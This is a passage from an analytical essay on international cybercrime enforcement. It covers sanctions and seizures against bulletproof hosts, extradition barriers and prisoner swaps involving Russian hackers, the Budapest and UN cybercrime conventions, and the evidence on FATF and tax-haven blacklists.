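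Under the sanctions, anyone in Australia who deals with Media Land can go to prison for ten years, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP supports government sanctions on two dark web services and their operators* (2025). But banning business with a company doesn't disconnect its servers.

Zach Edwards, an analyst at Silent Push, said Media Land would stay online until the networks connecting it to the internet cut it off. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* reports that he named two of those networks, JSC RetnNet in Russia and RETN Limited in Britain. British authorities could put pressure on RETN Limited, but the sanctions don't bind a Russian carrier in Russia. If RETN Limited alone withdrew, Media Land's traffic could still leave through JSC RetnNet.

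The European Union sanctioned Media Land and Volosovik on 13 July 2026, eight months after the other three governments. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lists ML.Cloud, a sister company that supplied Media Land's technical infrastructure, as registered in Riga, Latvia. American prosecutors put ML.Cloud's headquarters in St Petersburg. If the EU entry is right, part of the business was registered inside the EU.

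The next day, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Volosovik, two colleagues and both companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* alleges that criminals using their services attacked 42 victims in 21 states and caused more than $62 million in losses. That is about 0.3% of the $20 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime in the previous year alone, but the actual losses may be higher because prosecutors charge only what they think they can prove. As far as is publicly known, the defendants were still in Russia. Whether a state will extradite its own citizens is a separate problem.

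After eight months of sanctions on Media Land, Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said that the people behind it were "likely still shielding criminal activity", as Lyngaas reports in *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*. The sanctions may still have raised Media Land's costs or scared off some customers, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

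### Hosts whose machines police can reach

Police can act more easily when the machines are in a country that cooperates. In November 2025, the same month as the Media Land sanctions, Dutch police seized servers belonging to a bulletproof host known as CrazyRDP. They could remove the machines themselves, so they did not need to persuade any carrier to refuse the host's traffic. A seizure can also give investigators whatever customer data is on the machines, which blocking traffic does not.

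The authorities used both methods against First VPN, a service that helped ransomware groups hide where they were connecting from. European police took down its infrastructure in May 2026 with the FBI's help, and the United States sanctioned its administrator in July (SC Media, *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026).

Media Land was partly within reach of foreign police because, according to the American indictment, its infrastructure also operated out of China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Its Russian head office protected the owners and their records, but Dutch police could still seize a server in a Dutch data centre. Hosts presumably accept this risk because they can rent a replacement for any machine they lose, and because machines in western Europe and the United States are fast, cheap and harder for defenders to block without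 also blocking legitimate businesses.

On 27 October 2026, American prosecutors announced that they had seized the domain name virtualine.net under a court order. This was the only action the authorities announced in the Virtualine case. The company had kept hosting a site that sold sexual images of children after police in Germany, Canada and Australia sent it notices. According to the Department of Justice, it was still hosting a newer site for the same customer on the day of the announcement.

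TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, said that the domain seizure had disrupted Virtualine but did not show that its operator had stopped work. According to TRM figures reported by Kapko (2026) in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, Virtualine received almost a fifth of the money from identified criminal sources that reached the bulletproof hosts TRM tracks in 2026. About 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine that TRM could attribute came from a single Russian drug market, and about 5% came from ransomware groups.

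### Where the customers go

Police could close hosts repeatedly and achieve very little if the criminals move to other hosts. The best-known test came in November 2008, when two carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled much of the world's spam. By most estimates, spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. It returned to about its old level within several months, as the spammers re-established themselves elsewhere.

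The McColo case suggests that disconnecting a host can have a large but temporary effect. It is only one case, from a time when much of the spam business depended on a single company. Criminals can now choose from dozens of bulletproof hosts, so losing one should cause a smaller drop and a faster recovery. Even if Virtualine had vanished in October and none of its customers had found another host, about four-fifths of the criminal money TRM tracks in this market would have kept flowing.

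Recent evidence on displacement is thinner. Intel 471 says the leading hosts, including Yalishanda, have largely stayed the same for years, while newcomers have taken shares of the market. Edwards said in November 2025 that the industry was "thriving and growing", after the United States had sanctioned two Russian hosts, Aeza and Zservers, that year. But an industry can grow despite effective sanctions if demand rises fast enough, and Silent Push sells protection against these hosts. Leatherman said in July 2026 that the FBI was still looking for signs of Media Land's customers moving elsewhere.

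Payment records might eventually show how many of Virtualine's customers moved to other hosts, because cryptocurrency transactions are public and a customer who changes hosts may keep using the same wallet. Researchers could compare what those customers paid all hosts before and after October 2026. They would probably underestimate how many had moved, because they would miss customers who switched to new wallets.

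The agencies want some displacement. CISA's guide is partly meant to push criminals onto legitimate hosting companies, which respond to complaints and court orders. Moving from Media Land to an ordinary German company doesn't stop a ransomware gang, but it lets German police get access to the gang's server.

### Refusing the traffic

Outside networks can, in principle, isolate a bulletproof host without help from the government that shelters it. Edwards wants police to put more pressure on the carriers. CISA's guide suggests that internet providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their peering contracts. Under one version, they would block all the malicious address ranges in a network for a set period, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network's operator, or the operator's carrier, to confirm that the abusive customers were gone. If nobody acted, they would block the ranges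 again.

Getting carriers to disconnect a host is another weakest-link problem, because one willing carrier is enough to keep it connected. But carriers have more to lose than most hold-outs. Suppose a carrier gets 1% of its revenue from a bulletproof host, and other networks threaten to disconnect the carrier completely unless it drops the host. Dropping the host would cost the carrier 1% of its revenue, while keeping it would cost all of its revenue if the other networks carried out the threat. The carrier should therefore drop the host if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that they will.

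They may not mean it, because disconnecting the carrier would also cut their own customers off from the 99%. The same problem arises with smaller blocks. CISA warns that criminals often spread their servers across several networks so that the servers make up only a small part of each. If 200 of a network's 10,000 addresses belong to criminals, blocking the whole network cuts off 49 legitimate addresses for every criminal one. Blocking only the 200 avoids this, but the list goes out of date as the criminals change addresses, and legitimate customers may inherit the old ones. The agencies recommend narrow blocks, regular reviews and a quick way for people to appeal.

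Companies and infrastructure in third countries limit the threat further. Aeza used front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and Media Land had infrastructure in China. A Russian carrier might keep serving a host despite the commercial risk because its government wants it to. Other networks could refuse that carrier's traffic, and then the traffic of any carrier that still accepted it, but this soon amounts to cutting off a whole country.

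It also matters who decides what counts as a haven. In 2026 Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider, at the request of American authorities. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider's Server at US Request* treats the case as a sign of how exposed European internet companies are to American law. Whittaker (2026) argues in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* that the United States is using sanctions to punish its critics, including by forcing foreign internet providers to shut down. He describes how Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account and use of her credit card after the United States sanctioned her in 2025. A carrier that has seen sanctions used this way has some reason to doubt the next request, even one about a real bulletproof host.

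Networks that don't trust one another's lists can still block traffic at their own borders. A hospital that refuses connections from Media Land's addresses gets some protection whatever RetnNet does, much as Hungary gets some by vaccinating foxes on its own side of the border. But this is suppression, in the sense used for diseases, because attackers can relay their traffic through an ordinary server in a third country, and the hospital has to keep updating its filters as long as the hosting company operates.

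## Suspects whom states will not hand over

Alexander Volosovik, the owner of the hosting company Media Land, has faced American charges since July 2026 and is apparently still in Russia. Police elsewhere can seize servers he rents out in their countries, but they can't arrest him. Most people in Russia who commit cybercrime against foreigners are equally safe while they stay there.

### From indictment to trial

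In the United States, a serious case usually begins with an indictment, in which a grand jury of ordinary citizens agrees that prosecutors have enough evidence to bring charges. Prosecutors often keep the indictment secret so that the suspect doesn't know to avoid foreign travel.

Much of the evidence may be abroad, and investigators can't order a foreign company to produce it. They have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence on its behalf. A prosecutor sends the request to the justice ministry, which forwards it to its foreign counterpart. Officials there check it against their own law and pass it to a local prosecutor, who may need a court order to get the records. The records then come back by the same route. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, found in 2014 that replies commonly took six to 24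 months. Many internet companies delete their logs sooner than that.

Extradition is the surrender of a suspect for trial in another country. It normally requires a treaty, and the act must usually be a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. In May 2000 a program called the Love Bug spread by email to millions of computers. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a computing student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so prosecutors there dropped the case and the United States could not extradite him. The Philippines passed one within weeks, but it did not apply to earlier acts.

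Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and Article 61 of its constitution forbids handing over a citizen to any other state. These are larger obstacles than dual criminality, since hacking is a crime in Russia too. Bans on extraditing citizens are common. Germany extradites its citizens only to other EU countries and international courts, and Brazil does not extradite people who were born Brazilian. A state with such a ban is supposed to try the suspect itself, so the ban creates a haven only if its prosecutors also decline to act.

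### What Russia tolerates

Several ransomware programs written by Russian speakers, including those of the REvil and DarkSide gangs, checked a computer's language settings before locking its files, and stopped if they found Russian or one of several languages of neighbouring countries. The criminals evidently expected much more trouble from attacking local victims than foreign ones.

Russian courts do punish hackers who steal from Russians. In 2022 a court in Yekaterinburg sentenced the leader of the Lurk gang, which had stolen more than a billion roubles from Russian banks and companies, to 14 years in prison. But prosecuting these hackers while leaving alone those who attack only foreigners doesn't prove that the state has made a deal with anyone. Police in most countries attend to local victims first, and a Russian detective with no Russian complainant has little to work with.

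The leaked Conti chats are better evidence. Conti was a ransomware gang that announced its support for the Russian government the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Two days later, someone sympathetic to Ukraine began publishing tens of thousands of the gang's internal messages. In one message from 2021, a member reported that a Russian investigator had reopened an old case because the Americans had asked about Russian hackers. The investigator wanted to see the gang's people, but only as witnesses. If the message was accurate, the authorities knew who some of the members were and did not treat them as suspects.

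In January 2022 the FSB, Russia's main security service, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. The US government had been pressing Russia about ransomware since the previous summer. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the raids, and Russian officials later said that the Americans had ended the talks on cybercrime.

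Russian prosecutors took eight of the REvil suspects to court, mainly over stolen payment-card data rather than the ransomware attacks. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years. The other four pleaded guilty and received five years in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already spent in custody. By contrast, Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out attacks with REvil's software, when he entered Poland in 2021. Poland extradited him, and a court in Texas sentenced him to 13 years and seven months.

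The raids make it hard for Russia to claim that it can't find such people. They also suggest that it may act against them when it wants something from the victims' government, although one episode during a diplomatic crisis is weak evidence of a general policy.

### Tolerance and direction

A government directs hackers when it chooses their targets or pays for results. Evidence that a government tolerates hackers by leaving them alone is often presented as if it proved that the government directs them.

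Language checks and light sentences show tolerance at most. The Conti chats suggest slightly more. In them, two senior members discussed spying on a contributor to Bellingcat, an investigative group that had named FSB officers suspected of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The two seemed to think the FSB would be interested, but the messages don't establish that the FSB had asked for anything.

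The case for state direction is much stronger in the theft of data on some 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014. American prosecutors charged two FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, along with two hackers they had allegedly used. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, had been arrested in Europe at American request and had escaped to Russia. The prosecutors alleged that the FSB officers, instead of detaining him, gave him Yahoo as a target and passed him information to help him avoid detection by foreign police. Belan allegedly also used his access to make money for himself. Britain's National Crime Agency has also said that Russian intelligence gave tasks to the gang Evil Corp before 2019.

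A government that only tolerates a gang loses little by arresting its members, as Russia did with REvil, so modest pressure or a favour in return could be enough. It would probably take more to persuade a government that uses the gang, because arrests would deprive it of a source of intelligence.

### North Korea as the thief

The North Korean state itself carries out thefts. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI attributed the theft to an operation it calls TraderTraitor, which it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

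Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, cites estimates by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, that North Korea caused almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 and more than $13 billion in losses since 2021. If the $13 billion includes the Binance theft, that theft accounts for nearly half of it.

An extradition request to Pyongyang would be useless because the authorities who would receive it work for the government that ran the operation. Investigators went after the money instead. They and the industry had frozen about $3 billion by early November, but several trading platforms said they could not block anyone because of their decentralised design. Elliptic, another tracing firm, found the thieves moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which would amount to roughly 600,000 moves in the six months a request for legal assistance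 could take.

North Korea's helpers abroad are a little easier to reach. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hacking at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who risk having the money frozen. China doesn't extradite its own citizens either, though launderers may travel abroad. Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman, Mun Chol Myong, to the United States in 2021 on money-laundering charges, and North Korea cut diplomatic ties with Malaysia in response. A small country might reasonably hesitate to extradite someone in a similar case.

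### Arrests on holiday

The weakest-link problem works against a wanted hacker who goes abroad, because the police need only one of the countries he visits to cooperate.

Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, sold stolen payment-card data. He was careful about where he travelled, and in July 2014 he was on holiday in the Maldives, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The Maldivian authorities still handed him to American agents, who flew him to Guam. Russia called this a kidnapping. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for crimes that prosecutors said had caused $169 million in losses.

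Vladislav Klyushin ran a Moscow technology company with Russian government contracts. He and his partners made about $93 million by trading on company earnings reports that hackers had stolen before publication. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021 when he arrived for a skiing holiday, and Switzerland extradited him that December to the United States, where he was sentenced to nine years in prison. His co-defendant Ivan Ermakov, a former military intelligence officer whom the United States had also charged over the hacking of the 2016 election, stayed in Russia and has not stood trial.

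Extradition can take much longer when several governments want the same suspect. Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik in July 2017. American prosecutors accused him of running BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange that criminals used to launder money. France and Russia also requested his extradition, Russia on a comparatively minor fraud charge. A suspect returned to Russia this way may face a short sentence or none. Greece sent Vinnik to France first, where a court sentenced him to five years, and he reached the United States only in August 2022. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

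### Prisoner swaps

On 1 August 2024 Russia and several Western countries exchanged 24 prisoners. Those who went to Russia included Seleznev, Klyushin and Vadim Krasikov, who had murdered a man in a Berlin park. Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. In February 2025 the United States released Vinnik in return for Marc Fogel, an American schoolteacher. In January 2026 France released Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player whom the United States had accused of negotiating ransoms for a ransomware gang, and Russia freed the French researcher Laurent Vinatier.

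Russia and the United States deny that they made another swap in October 2026, when Russia freed Stephen Hubbard, a 74-year-old American whom it had jailed as a mercenary. According to Reuters' *Russia, U.S. Deny That American Hubbard Was Released in Exchange* (2026), some people, including a former American ambassador, suspected a link with Mikhail Zvinchuk, a Russian war blogger whom the United States accuses of election interference. Montenegro had briefly detained Zvinchuk before releasing him. President Trump said the United States gave up nobody.

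Prisoner swaps shorten punishment but don't cancel it. Seleznev served ten years of his 27 and Klyushin three years and four months of his nine, a little over a third in both cases. Vinnik spent seven and a half years in custody in three countries, although no American court had sentenced him by the time he left. A hacker also can't count on being swapped. Seleznev's father sat in parliament and Klyushin had worked for the government, and Russia may have less interest in retrieving someone without connections.

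The greater harm from swaps may be to other travellers. If Russia can recover its citizens by releasing foreigners, it has a reason to arrest foreigners. *Russia frees American Stephen Hubbard after over 4 years behind bars* (Litvinova and Tucker, 2026) quotes Hubbard's sister as saying he had been held as "bait". This is close to the ransom problem in Barrett's theory of eradication, except that here the hold-out can arrest more people to trade. There have been too few exchanges to show how many arrests they have caused, and Russia was already jailing foreigners on doubtful charges before 2024.

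### What arrests and treaties deter

Very few cybercrimes lead to an arrest. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that American authorities made arrests in about three of every 1,000 reported incidents. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) says that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision.

The risk is larger for a suspect whom prosecutors have already charged and who travels often. Suppose he has a 3% chance of arrest on each trip abroad. Over 20 trips, his chance of arrest is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. He can avoid that risk by taking his holidays inside Russia. An indictment that never leads to an arrest therefore mostly limits his foreign travel and perhaps drives away some business partners. That is a real penalty for someone rich, but probably a small one beside the millions he can earn.

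The best statistical evidence on deterrence comes from a 2017 study of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, by Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang. They examined denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic, in 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They found that attacks fell by at least 11.8% in countries that enforced the convention. They found no such effect in countries that had joined but opted out of part of the international cooperation, and they saw signs that attackers had moved to targets elsewhere. The data are about twenty years old and cover one simple kind of attack, but they suggest that criminals respond to the risk of a cross-border investigation, and that some of the benefit to one country comes at the expense of others.

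### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Countries that join the convention must outlaw a common list of offences, such as breaking into computers and online fraud, which largely removes the Love Bug problem. They must also cooperate with one another and give their police powers to secure electronic evidence. The treaty had 82 parties by July 2026, including the United States and Japan.

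Russia and China have not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected for years to a clause that lets investigators access data stored in another member country without asking its government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees.

A newer protocol is meant to shorten the delays in legal assistance by letting police send an order for a customer's details directly to a service provider in another member country. It needs five ratifications to take effect. It had 52 signatures by July 2026, but only Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it.

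### The convention signed in Hanoi

The United Nations' own cybercrime convention exists largely because of Russia, as Propp (2026) notes in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Many Western governments at first opposed any worldwide treaty, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) in *From Budapest to Hanoi*. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*.

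The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* had 96 signatories by early December 2026, including Canada, which had stayed away from the signing in Hanoi. The United States has not signed. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. The treaty's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists Russia, China and Iran among the countries that signed in Hanoi. It also lists North Korea, which did so almost exactly a year before the Binance theft.

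Under Article 37 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, countries agree to treat the listed offences as grounds for extradition if the act is a crime in both countries. A government may still refuse on grounds in its own law. If it refuses only because the suspect is its citizen, it must, on request, pass the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay. The text also requires countries to staff a contact point around the clock and, when another member asks, to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while the formal request is on its way.

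Article 61 of Russia's constitution bars the extradition of Russian citizens. A treaty duty to prosecute suspects who are not extradited would apply between Russia and the United States only if both ratified the treaty. Prosecutors would then have to handle the case as they would a comparable domestic one, and they could still decide that the evidence was too weak. A dissatisfied government could not easily take the matter further, since all three countries that have ratified so far have opted out of the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. If a state ran the hackers itself, the prosecutors handling the case would answer to the same government.

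### The human-rights objections

Rights groups have urged governments not to ratify the UN cybercrime treaty. The epicenter.works *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) criticises the treaty for extending well beyond attacks on computers. Countries must help one another collect electronic evidence for any "serious crime", defined as an offence punishable by four years in prison or more. In some countries that could include criticism of the government. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, adds that the treaty has no means of suspending a state that persistently abuses human rights.

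The text gives a reluctant government quite a lot of room to refuse a request. It may refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or "other essential interests", or if the act is not a crime under its own law. It has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. It must consult the requesting government before most refusals and give its reasons.

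Germany could turn down a Russian request for a dissident's emails fairly easily. The danger is greater where both governments are willing to cooperate. If two states both jail people for insulting their leaders, neither has any reason to refuse the other's request, and an exile living in one of them may never learn about it.

Russia could protect Volosovik with the same exceptions that Germany could use to protect the dissident. A treaty strict enough to end Russia's safe haven would also make it harder for people to escape persecution. Governments that care about this will not sign one without safeguards that Russia would presumably reject.

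The list of offences may also grow. Western delegations kept speech crimes out of the treaty during the negotiations, according to Michael Geist's blog (2026), but governments are due to meet in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all clause for other harmful online acts. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information made with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences.

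China has also proposed making companies liable for providing technical support or payment services that they knew, or should have known, criminals were using. This could cover a bulletproof host like Media Land and, depending on how a court reads "should have known", an ordinary hosting company whose customers include a government's critics.

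## Blacklists and loss of market access

Russia loses little by refusing to extradite a hacker, but a government that shelters criminals' money has more to lose because it usually needs foreign banks to move that money in and out. Since 2000, groups of mostly rich countries have exploited this need by publishing lists of states with weak financial rules and leaving banks and investors to react.

### How a list becomes a penalty

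The best-known lists come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries and several others founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 39 members, and its rules have no legal force. Under one rule, banks must identify their customers and check the risky ones more closely. Most countries outside FATF belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same rules.

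Experts from other countries check how well each government applies FATF's standards. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe a team of about five people who collect documents, visit the country for around ten working days and draft a report. FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks later and decide its final contents.

FATF gives a government with poor results some time to improve. If the government doesn't do enough, FATF names it in one of the statements it publishes every February, June and October. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under FATF's supervision, and the black list is for those that have made too little progress or won't cooperate.

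Grey-listing harms a country through the way banks respond. Unlike American sanctions on a hosting company like Aeza, it doesn't forbid anyone to do business with its target. But regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers, and in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center the political scientist Julia Morse put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. A bank in New York has no obvious way to judge the risk of a customer in Panama. FATF's list is a simple guide, and many banks feed it into automated systems that update when FATF publishes. Payments to and from a newly listed country then face more questions and delays. Some banks stop serving the country's banks altogether, which can cut those banks off from dollar payments.

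Morse calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). A bank has a reason to drop a risky customer whatever other banks do, because it is protecting itself from a fine. With bulletproof hosts, by contrast, each carrier would prefer that another carrier disconnect the host.

### Who is on the lists

Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on FATF's black list. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF wants all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

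The grey list changes more often. *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reports that FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June 2026 and removed Algeria and Namibia. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, all listed since June 2024. Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

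Tax havens face separate lists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, named 42 uncooperative havens in 2009. It now relies mainly on peer reviews by its Global Forum, which checks whether governments share tax information. The European Union uses those reviews for its own list. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026), that list has covered eight jurisdictions since 9 October 2026: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu.

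The EU added Vietnam to its list in February 2026 after a poor Global Forum review and removed it eight months later, once it had made reforms and obtained a new review. Panama spent more than six and a half years on the list and left after changing a rule that exempted some foreign income from tax.

### What a listing costs

Economists disagree about how much money a listed country loses. The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund. They used quarterly data for emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, including 28 that FATF had grey-listed. Countries get listed because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions also put off investors, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a statistical procedure to select, from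 2,842 possible control variables, those that best predicted either capital flows or listing.

Economists found that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of a grey-listing, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment, and bank lending and other flows each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of quarterly GDP. The estimated fall in total inflows was 4.8% when the economists looked only one quarter either side of the listing and 8.2% when they looked at four.

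Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect using newer data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed at some point. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Because a country's institutions don't get worse that quickly, the drop is good evidence that the listing itself reduces inflows.

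Other researchers have found little or no effect from blacklisting. Among the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold summarise, Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows across 38 tax havens, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect across 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki studied monthly payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

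Morse estimated that listing cut foreign banks' lending to a country by about 15%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. In the version published in 2024, they challenge Morse's estimate most directly, pointing out that gaps in the data had left only ten listed countries in the analysis. When they included all 47, along with 88 that FATF had never listed, the estimated fall in lending was about 3% and could not be distinguished from zero. They also found no significant loss of direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. They attribute these results to banks consulting dozens of lists and buying detailed reports on individual clients, which are more informative than a country's place on one list.

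Both sides may be partly right. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. An average over all listed countries could easily hide that. My reading would be wrong if another event caused the sudden drop at publication, but that seems unlikely because FATF has published its lists on dozens of dates. A modest loss, mainly in countries that rely on foreign finance, fits most of the results.

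Even the smaller estimate can overstate the harm to a government. Capital inflows are loans and investments, not income, so a country that receives $500 million less is not $500 million poorer. Some of the money may also arrive by other routes. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows after listings, and Lagarda and Verastegui's data exclude informal transfers and cryptocurrency.

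### Coming off the list

Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of their losses after a country left the grey list. Banks that have closed accounts in a country find it expensive to open them again. The incomplete recovery reduces the reward for reform.

The threat of a listing can persuade a government to reform even when the listing itself would not. Suppose a government earns 200 a year from lax banking rules and would lose 300 a year if FATF listed it. If it reforms in time to avoid the listing, it gives up 200 but avoids losing 300, so it gains 100 by reforming. If it reforms after being listed and banks return only half of what they took away, it recovers 150 but gives up 200, so it does better to stay on the list.

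### New laws in listed countries

There is stronger evidence that listing countries changes their laws than that it affects financial flows. Morse found that in 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had strong laws against financing terrorism, while none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after being listed, almost every country had such a law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over a similar period. Listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one.

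Compliance by listed countries is partly a nearly automatic result of the process, because a country has to fix the faults FATF names before it can leave the list. But Morse found that countries moved fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, which suggests that financial pressure also played a part. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending dropped sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing, and remittance companies pressed for new laws. Bankers in other countries who would normally oppose regulation also asked their governments for more of it.

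Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that governments act because they fear the lists, though they think the fear is mostly unfounded. If they are right, blacklisting depends on a belief that could fade as finance ministries read the research.

### Deposits that moved to other havens

A haven that gives in may lose its customers to another. The clearest evidence comes from the 2009 campaign against tax havens. In April the G20 governments threatened sanctions against the 42 havens on the OECD's list unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. All of them agreed within five days. By the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties, and the G20 had declared the era of bank secrecy over.

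Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential data on who held deposits where, such as how much French residents kept in Swiss banks in each quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the campaign began, total deposits in havens were unchanged, but the havens that had signed the fewest treaties had gained deposits at the expense of those that had signed the most.

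A recording revealed that an adviser to one of the richest people in France had suggested moving two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

The 12-treaty rule made it easy for tax evaders to find a haven that had no treaty with their home country. The world has about 220 countries and territories, so if 52 havens had each picked 12 partners at random, a typical country would have had treaties with about three of them. France surely did better, but a tax evader needs only one haven without a treaty. Havens also had an incentive to sign as few treaties as the rule allowed, because each new one drove away some depositors. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement covering everyone at once would work better.

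The treaties were weak even where they applied, because a tax authority could ask only about a named person it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted that more than 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have missed more than 95% of them.

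### Automatic exchange and the American gap

Governments then adopted something much closer to Johannesen and Zucman's single agreement. Under the Common Reporting Standard, introduced in 2013, banks identify customers who are tax residents of other participating countries and report their accounts every year. The bank's government passes the reports to the customer's government, even if nobody suspects the customer of anything. More than 100 jurisdictions have signed agreements to exchange information automatically, according to Bomare and Collin's *When Bankers Become Informants*.

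The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell by about two-thirds in ten years, and credits the automatic exchange of bank information. In Denmark, this exchange may have closed up to 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid, according to the Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026). Countries with less capable tax authorities than Denmark's may have gained less. Boas, Collin and colleagues, using data from 26 countries, find that wealth held abroad is still concentrated in tax havens. That is compatible with less evasion, because people can keep money in a haven such as Switzerland and declare it.

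The United States has not joined the system. A 2010 law known as FATCA requires foreign banks to report their American customers, and lets the government withhold 30% of certain payments from the United States to banks that refuse. The United States gives other governments much less information in return. Morse notes that leaked documents such as the Pandora Papers showed foreigners hiding money behind American trusts and property. Given what happened in 2009, some evaders have probably moved their money to the United States for the same reason.

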